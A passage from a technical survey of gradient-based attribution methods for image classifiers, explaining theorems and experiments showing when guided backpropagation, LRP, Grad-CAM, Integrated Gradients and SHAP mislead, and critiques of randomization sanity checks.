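A small example shows why. Suppose an image patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the layer has four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond, because a filter's product with the patch must be positive to pass the ReLU. If both receive a signal of 1 from the layer above, the backward pass adds the two filters and gets (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. If the signals are 1 and −1, ordinary backpropagation gets (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the negative signal, and when there are hundreds of random filters, the remaining ones still average out to the patch. Putting all the patches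 back in place restores the image, whichever class the signal started from.

The number of filters this takes depends on the size of the filters, not of the image. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimated that keeping the error below 0.1 would take at most about a thousand filters. In a network without convolutions, where each neuron has a weight for every pixel, the effect almost disappears. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons, such a network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

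For trained networks, Nie and colleagues had only an informal argument. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out and the result is a partial copy of the image. To explain why the copy hardly depends on the class, they compared two neurons in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that their weights had very similar distributions. This is weak support, since two neurons with the same distribution of weights can still respond to different things. The experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching the class changed the plain gradient map of the trained VGG-16 much more than the guided backpropagation map. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat, the gradient map changed considerably and the guided backpropagation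 map hardly changed.

This result applies to Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine lines from guided backpropagation, but not to Grad-CAM, which uses the true gradient. Many of the fine lines in a Guided Grad-CAM picture are copies of edges in the image, so a sharp whisker there is not evidence that the network used the whisker.

### Backward rules that lose the later layers

A related problem affects methods that send a relevance score backwards instead of a gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation all have versions that split each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

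$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i\Big)v = (\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$$

Here $v$ is the vector of output scores, which specifies the class, and $\gamma^{\top}v$ is a single number. The map therefore has the same pattern $c$ for every class, and only its overall strength changes. Rescaling the map for display removes that difference too.

Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its score to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. A score of (1, 0) at the top becomes (0.667, 0.333) after one layer and (0.506, 0.494) after four. The opposite score, (0, 1), becomes (0.494, 0.506) after four layers, so the two resulting maps are almost identical. The columns of the first matrix that redistributes the scores span a cone, and each further matrix of this kind narrows the cone toward a single direction.

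The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions mix only neighbouring cells, so convergence across the whole image is slower. Real networks also have a finite number of layers, so the later layers lose most of their influence but not necessarily all of it.

Sixt and colleagues measured the loss on 200 ImageNet images in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from two random vectors and calculated how similar the resulting directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. They also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored 0.4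 to 0.8. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, was the only modified rule that did not converge, because it lets positive and negative scores influence each other.

Guided backpropagation also produced nearly the same map for every class, but the theorem does not cover it because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. For this method, Sixt and colleagues relied on the explanation by Nie and colleagues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single theory for both groups of methods, with milder assumptions that don't require non-negative matrices. This theory and Nie and colleagues' explanation both fit tests from 2018, in which guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when researchers randomized the weights of a network's later layers.

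The loss may be harmless in some applications. Sixt and colleagues gave the example of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features of a brain scan may be enough and the scan contains no second object to confuse with the first. The loss matters most when an image contains evidence for several classes. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM because gradients can be positive or negative. Sixt and colleagues list Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients among the methods that do not converge, but add that these methods may have other limitations.

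### Changing logit gradients without changing probabilities

One such limitation is the ambiguity of logits described earlier: adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this amount can be any function $g$ of the image:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

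The logit gradients can therefore take any form, depending on $g$. For example, suppose a two-class network uses only the first of two pixels. Adding five times the second pixel's value to both logits makes the second pixel the brighter one in the gradient map, although it still doesn't affect the classification.

| | Original network | With $5x_2$ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class A | $2x_1$ | $2x_1 + 5x_2$ |
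| Logit of class B | $-2x_1$ | $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ |
| Difference between the logits | $4x_1$ | $4x_1$ |
| Probability of class A at $x_1 = 0.25$ | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of A's logit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 and 0 | 2 and 5 |

The argument holds regardless of the network's architecture or training. It applies to every method that differentiates a single logit, including gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients when applied to logits.

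Grad-CAM is a partial exception because it differentiates the logit with respect to the last feature maps. An added function that bypasses these maps, like the one in the table, doesn't change Grad-CAM's weights. But if the function works through the feature maps, it changes Grad-CAM too, as in the earlier example where the map went blank when both classes' weights fell by the same amount.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this kind of change on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heat maps computed from logits at the last convolutional layer highlighted the upper left corner of the image more or less regardless of the class, while those computed from probabilities did not change. The experiment shows that a deliberate alteration can cause severe distortion, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary network's logit gradient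 is common to all classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two training runs could produce networks that differ in this way without anyone intending it, but doesn't give a frequency.

Differentiating the probability, or the difference between two logits, removes the ambiguity. In the example, the gradient of the difference is 4 and 0 in both networks. Neither choice is standard. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution research generally doesn't distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities, even though the choice affects results. In its experiments, CAM-based methods tended to do better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Using probabilities doesn't completely solve the problem, since Srinivas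 and Fleuret also constructed a case in which networks have similar training losses but very different loss gradients.

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is strange that they usually look reasonable. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested an explanation based on another reading of the logits. If all classes are equally common, a network's logits also define a probability density for the images of each class:

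$$p(x \mid y = c) \propto \exp\big(S_c(x)\big)$$

The logit gradient then points towards changes that would make the image more typical of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that ordinary training happens to bring this density close to the real distribution of images, which would give the gradients their structure. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that improves the match. The gradient maps became more structured and did better in their tests, while worsening the match had the opposite effect. The extra term also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If the conjecture is right, a bright ear in the gradient map for "dog" may mean that ears are typical of dog photographs, not that the network used the ear to distinguish "dog" from "wolf".

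Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that people can change attribution maps almost at will while barely changing the predictions.

### Shifting the input

Maps can also depend on how software encodes an image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that differ only in this respect. The second network receives the same images with a constant $m$ added, and the biases in its first layer compensate for the shift:

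$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b$$

The two networks therefore have identical values after the first layer's weighted sum, and their outputs and gradients are also identical. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should give the same map for both networks, a requirement they called input invariance.

Even for a function of one variable, gradient times input can change when a constant is added to the input and the function is adjusted to give the same output. Let $f(x) = 3x + 1$, and let $g(x) = 3x - 29$ be the same function for inputs that are 10 higher, so $f(2) = g(12) = 7$. Both have a gradient of 3, but gradient times input gives $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ for $f$ and $3 \cdot 12 = 36$ for $g$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 6 and 36.

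Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small network that had no convolutional layers. One version of the network used pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, while gradient times input did not. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging. By choosing the shift, they also made a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient-times-input map of a digit.

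Integrated Gradients can avoid this problem if the baseline moves with the data. If the inputs are 10 higher, the baseline that corresponds to 0 is 10, and the score is again $3 \cdot (12 - 10) = 6$. In experiments, the maps of the two versions agreed when the baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the shifted data. That baseline failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, because a uniform image no longer represented black. A baseline of black plus the checkerboard would have worked, since the difference between image and baseline would have been the same as before.

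The result is therefore more a reason to choose the baseline by what it depicts than a flaw in the mathematics of Integrated Gradients. This matters in practice because image software often subtracts the average colour of the training images before passing a photograph to the network, so zero represents that average colour instead of black. Gradient times input can't be defended this way because it has no adjustable baseline.

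Grad-CAM gives the same map for both networks, because the shift changes neither the last feature maps nor their gradients. However, Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by feature-map values, so a similar shift in the feature maps themselves would change its map. Suppose a feature map has cells with values of 0 and 2 and a Grad-CAM weight of 3, which gives scores of 0 and 6. If every cell were 10 higher and the next layer's bias compensated, the scores would be 30 and 36, and both cells would look important. This problem is mostly theoretical in networks with a ReLU just before the last feature maps, because a zero there naturally means that the filter did not respond.

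### Pixels that only cancel noise

A network can rely on a pixel that contains no information about the class. Haufe and colleagues introduced a simple example in 2014, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common attribution methods deal with it. The label is a signal $z$ of 1 or −1, and there are two features:

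$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The noise $\eta$ is independent of the label. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a skin lesion and $x_2$ the brightness of the background, which depends only on the lighting. $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label, but subtracting it from $x_1$ gives a perfect prediction. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

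The best predictor has a gradient of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a map of absolute gradients shows them as equally important. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the features are 4 and 3, and gradient times input gives 4 and −3, as does Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero. Guided backpropagation has the same problem because it reduces to the plain gradient in a linear model. Wilming and colleagues analysed a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The weight of the suppressor, $x_2$, is then $-\rho s_1/s_2$ times that of the informative feature, $x_1$. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in absolute terms, so looking only at the highest scores would not exclude it.

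Wilming and colleagues regard this as an error. By their definition, a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label, and people usually assume that a highlighted region has one. They worry that a pathologist who looks for familiar patterns in a map could come away with false beliefs about a disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) takes the same view and calls these methods "suppressor attributors". *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark with linear data, found that many popular methods performed poorly for this reason.

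The opposing argument is that the map describes the model correctly, because the model does use $x_2$. Changing the background brightness changes the output, and removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. A map that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would be unfaithful, and an engineer who relied on it would not expect the network to fail under unusual lighting. The definition can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is bright, and each is bright half the time, independently of the other. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so neither could count as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that they did not study interactions or nonlinear models.

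The two sides are answering different questions. The attribution to $x_2$ is correct as a statement about the network but false as a statement about the disease. No method that uses only the network could avoid this error, because one can't tell from the network's weights why $x_2$ is useful. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the data. One of them takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for $x_2$ in the example because the output $z$ is independent of $x_2$. Researchers who want to discover which parts of a scan are related to a disease need such statistics, whereas the plain attribution is more appropriate for finding faults in a network.

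The analysis by Wilming and colleagues does not include Grad-CAM, but suppressors can also occur among feature maps, and whether Grad-CAM displays one depends on the sign of its weight. For example, a ResNet might have one feature map that responds to the lesion, with a weight of 1, and another that responds to the bright background, with a weight of −1. Neither contains negative values, so the background cells get negative totals and Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes them. The resulting map shows only the lesion, which looks right to a doctor but leaves out a region that the network uses. In the map for the opposite class, the signs of the weights are reversed, so Grad-CAM would highlight the background.

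### A theorem about Integrated Gradients and SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) gives the most general negative result. It concerns methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from baseline to image. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, have both properties.

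Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the network behaves near a given image, for instance whether its output rises or falls when a certain pixel gets brighter. They treated this as a choice between two hypotheses. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable network. For any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

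$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 and therefore does equally well.

This is because completeness makes the score depend on the baseline, which may be far from the image. With a single feature, a complete method must give it the score $f(x) - f(x')$. The functions in the table all equal 2 at $x = 2$, and the baseline is 0.

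| Function | Gradient at $x = 2$ | Integrated Gradients or SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 2 |
| $3x$ up to $x = 1$, then $4 - x$ | −1 | 2 |
| $4x - 3$ up to $x = 1$, then $x$ | 1 | 5 |

The first two functions have the same score, but near $x = 2$ one rises and the other falls. The first and third are identical near $x = 2$ but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the image and any score, some model has both. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many.

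The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood, which a black baseline does not do for a black pixel. It also requires the set of possible models to include functions that bend between the image and the baseline, like those in the table. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions, but linear models can't, and most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models.

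The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient is always enough to tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes to that feature are small enough. How small depends on the network. The range may be tiny in very deep networks, where gradients can differ almost randomly between neighbouring images (a problem called shattered gradients).

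The theorem shows that misleading networks exist, not that training produces them. To address this gap, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that a complete and linear method gets the direction of change wrong between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attribution scores with the actual effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. Gradients and SmoothGrad could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method tested, including plain gradients, was comparable to guessing.

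The image results are less damaging than they seem, because each test concerned a single pixel and people read attribution maps by region. A single pixel has so little influence on most networks that the direction of its effect is very hard to predict, and a map that fails to predict it may still locate an important object. However, the proof extends to groups of features, so the theorem's limits apply to regions as well as pixels.

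Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network many times to answer it. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, a user would vary the watermark, leave the rest of the image alone and record the output. This measures the watermark's effect directly, but it is slower than one backward pass and requires the user to already suspect the watermark. An attribution map could still suggest which regions to test, although the theorem means that a low score is no reason to skip one.

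Grad-CAM is not complete in general. In the earlier two-cell example, its scores added up to 5, while the logit was 2. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that Grad-CAM is reliable. In a ResNet, the scores before the final ReLU do add up to the logit apart from the bias, but the step from the last feature maps to the logit is linear, and linear models are the exception to the theorem. The scores give correct answers about that last step, but Grad-CAM has no comparable guarantee for questions about pixels.

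Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution method's scores informative about the network's behaviour near the image. Later accounts sometimes describe the theorem too broadly. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

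The 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and has nothing to do with sums. The proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, has checked it. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are almost always equally bright. One network may learn to use the left pixel and another the right one, with practically the same predictions. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two networks, but a stable one has to be the same. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two pixels tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

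This argument applies to any method that ranks features, including Grad-CAM if the cells of its grid are treated as features. The preprint's comparisons involve models for tabular data, such as random forests, but neighbouring parts of a photograph are also strongly correlated. The result concerns users who retrain a network and expect the same map, or who take one network's map as evidence about the images in general. It does not imply that the map of a particular network is wrong.

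## Sanity checks that randomize the network or its labels

The theorems above describe what can go wrong, mostly in simplified networks, while randomization tests check trained networks for one particular failure. A network stores everything it learns in its weights, so if a method gives the same map after the weights are replaced with random numbers, that map can't explain anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests and applied them to Grad-CAM and the other common gradient-based methods.

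### The two tests

The weight test starts with a trained network's map for one image and one class. In the cascading version, the researchers replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, recomputed the map for the same class and compared it with the original. They then randomized the layer before it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

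The label test compares the maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. The researchers trained the second network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If the two networks produce the same maps, the maps can't reflect the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a map that stays the same doesn't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

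The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. The researchers randomized its weights in 17 blocks. The others were a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The researchers ran the label test only on these small networks, so the evidence about large ones comes from the weight test.

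### Why measures of similarity disagree

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare maps. Two are rank correlations. One uses the signed scores, and the other uses their absolute values, so it treats strong evidence against a class like strong evidence for it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), compares the directions of edges in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Its gradients are changes in brightness within the map, not the gradients computed by backpropagation.

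An image of four pixels shows how far apart two of these measures can be:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient, randomized network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Gradient times input, randomized | 0 | 0 | −10 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two gradient-times-input maps is −1 when the signs are kept, because the highest and lowest pixels have swapped places. If the pixels are ranked by absolute value instead, the correlation is 1, because pixel 3 comes first, pixel 4 second and the black pixels last in both maps. In a real network only some of the signs flip, so the signed correlation falls to about 0 rather than −1.

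### Results by method

| Method | Inception v3 with random weights | Small networks trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM stays high | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, signs scramble | Digit stays visible, signs change |

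Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the checks, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Maps from the two failing methods barely changed, whichever layers the researchers randomized. This agrees with the theory that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. In Guided Grad-CAM, the reconstructed lines remain visible wherever the Grad-CAM map is above zero.

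The researchers also trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. A doctor shown either map could not have told whether the network had been trained.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird remained recognizable in their maps after the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

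Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs on a plain background, so two maps can match in many small windows even if their blobs are in different places. Adebayo and colleagues based their conclusion on the visible changes and the other measures.

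Grad-CAM's success on Inception v3 is also no evidence that it would succeed on networks such as VGG-16, because Inception v3 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the gradients does no harm there.

### How the image shows through

Integrated Gradients (with a black baseline) and gradient times input both multiply gradients by pixel values, and randomizing the weights changes only the gradients. Black pixels therefore still score zero, and bright pixels still tend to have large positive or negative scores. If the software displays absolute values, the object reappears in the map. The effect is strongest for images like MNIST digits, which are mostly black.

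Plain gradients contain no such factor, but they can still trace the outlines of an object in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues explained this with a network that applies one convolutional filter and a ReLU, then sums the results. Suppose an arbitrary, untrained filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its right-hand neighbour, and the image is a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. The filter gives 1, 1, −1, 3 and 3, and the ReLU blocks only the −1, which is at the edge. The gradients for the second to fifth pixels are then 1, −1, 2 and 1. The gradient is 1 inside both uniform areas and differs only at the two pixels on either side of the edge, so the map marks the edge although the network has learned nothing.

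An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for Inception v3 and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. A person can easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of why the network answered "bird", because the outline seems like a sensible reason for that answer.

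### What passing and failing establish

A map that fails the weight test can't explain what a network has learned. An engineer looking for a fault in the network needs a map that would look different without the fault, and a map that is the same for trained and random weights would not. Such a map may still be useful for finding objects. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared maps on VGG-16 and found that guided backpropagation from an early layer put its highest score on the labelled object in 88% of ImageNet-S images (photographs with outlined objects), compared with 83% for Grad-CAM++ and 46% for a random map. But a map can find objects without any information about how the network reached its decision.

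Passing a randomization check establishes much less than failing one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. In the earlier two-cell example, Grad-CAM gave the cells scores of 1 and 4, although the second cell contributed nothing to the logit. If random weights of −1 and −3 replace the original 2 and 0, the average gradient becomes −2 and the map goes blank. Grad-CAM passes because the map has changed completely, even though the original map was wrong. Grad-CAM can also pass and still be wrong in a large network. In the VGG-16 with a blind zone, it highlighted pixels that could not affect the output.

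### Objection: the comparison ignores signs

Some critics argue that methods can also fail these checks for reasons unrelated to their quality. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replies to the workshop paper named in its title, in which Adebayo and colleagues reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, defended only that method, using 50 MNIST images.

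They first pointed out that the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, score zero in both maps. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions is set to zero. This explains why the unsigned correlation had stayed close to 1 while Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network.

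When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized, and stayed there. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by the image. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gave maps with an average unsigned correlation of 0.424, so one would expect about 0.4 even from gradients that had nothing in common. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated their measures against pure noise, which gave values near 0. For a method that multiplies by the input, the image times noise is a fairer comparison. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

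*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded to this criticism by reporting rank correlations with and without signs and displaying the maps both ways. The two sides now largely agree that the scores of Integrated Gradients depend strongly on the weights, and that a heat map of absolute values hides much of this dependence. Sundararajan and Taly recommended displaying positive and negative scores separately, and agreed that the design of these visualizations needs more work. They also pointed out that although this test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, they had not shown that it was trustworthy.

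### Objection: the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images in these tests are too simple. The correct map for a trained network on an MNIST image highlights the digit, but an untrained network may respond to the digit too, because the image contains nothing else. In that case, similar maps from the two networks are not evidence against the attribution method. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many contain one object in the middle.

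To avoid it, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by whichever object belonged to a fixed group of five classes. A ResNet-18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy. In the examples they published, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so both methods passed.

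This is evidence that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights. It doesn't show that the method is safe for ordinary photographs with one centred object, where the trained and random maps look alike. Yona and Greenfeld gave example pictures without similarity scores and did not test Grad-CAM. They also concluded that the test may be too weak to be of much use, since two methods that behave very differently elsewhere can both pass it.

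Results can also vary with the type of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects in an image and reported that the maps of one, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

### Objection: randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) examined why two kinds of test ranked attribution methods differently. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 and averaged results over 1,000 ImageNet images. In the cascading weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But it did much better than all three when they blurred the highest-scoring parts of the image and measured how far the network's output fell. Binder and colleagues acknowledged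 that blurring tests are imperfect too, but the disagreement was large enough to need explaining, and they found two reasons for it.

One is that noise gets a good score. The formula for SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A program that ignored the network and drew new noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may simply be that one noisy map never matches another.

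The other explanation is that the early layers keep their learned weights until late in the cascade. If these layers do not respond to a smooth patch of lake or grass, later layers cannot either, so a faithful map has to leave the patch dark both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this by randomizing every layer of a VGG-16 after the twelfth. The layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps still showed the outlines of a fish and a golf ball.

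Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equally many strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. If the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the weak inputs' total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it, by a theorem of Binder and colleagues. Regions with high values in the last unrandomized layer will therefore usually dominate the map.

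ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. Because randomizing that layer hardly changed the network, a faithful map should have stayed nearly the same.

Their comparison did not include Grad-CAM, but the argument applies to it directly. Randomizing only the final linear layer of a ResNet leaves the last feature maps unchanged. A cell where all the feature maps are zero still scores zero with any weights, and the other cells get a new weighted combination of the same feature maps. The Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomization should therefore be somewhat similar.

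Binder and colleagues agreed that a map should respond to the weights, but objected to using the similarity score to rank methods. They recommended the score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect. Their argument doesn't apply to every failure, however. In the bone X-ray example, all the weights were random, so no learned structure remained that could make the two maps look alike.

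### Repairs to the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the test. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomizes the network from the first layer upward, so the learned early features disappear at once. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did considerably worse after this averaging, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of the gap between methods, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

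The efficient version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into interval $b$. $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, which is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over many intervals. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5 after randomization, $q$ is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expected a faithful map to become more disordered, so a higher $q$ is better.

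This measure doesn't account for location, which matters for Grad-CAM. The entropy depends only on how many pixels have each score. If randomization moves a bright blob from the dog to the sky without changing its size or brightness, $q$ is exactly 0.

The new versions changed the rankings considerably. In the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked ahead of plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also included a map of random numbers as a lower bound, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP ranked below it, though by small margins. They concluded that all the methods scored poorly in absolute terms but passed the yes-or-no test, because every map changed at least slightly. Guided backpropagation's pass is compatible with its poor 2018 result, since a change can be large enough to measure but too small for someone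 looking at the maps to notice.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after a minor disturbance to the image or the weights and react to a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a group of methods that included Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the results on ImageNet were:

| Version of the test | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
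|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.637 | 0.673 |
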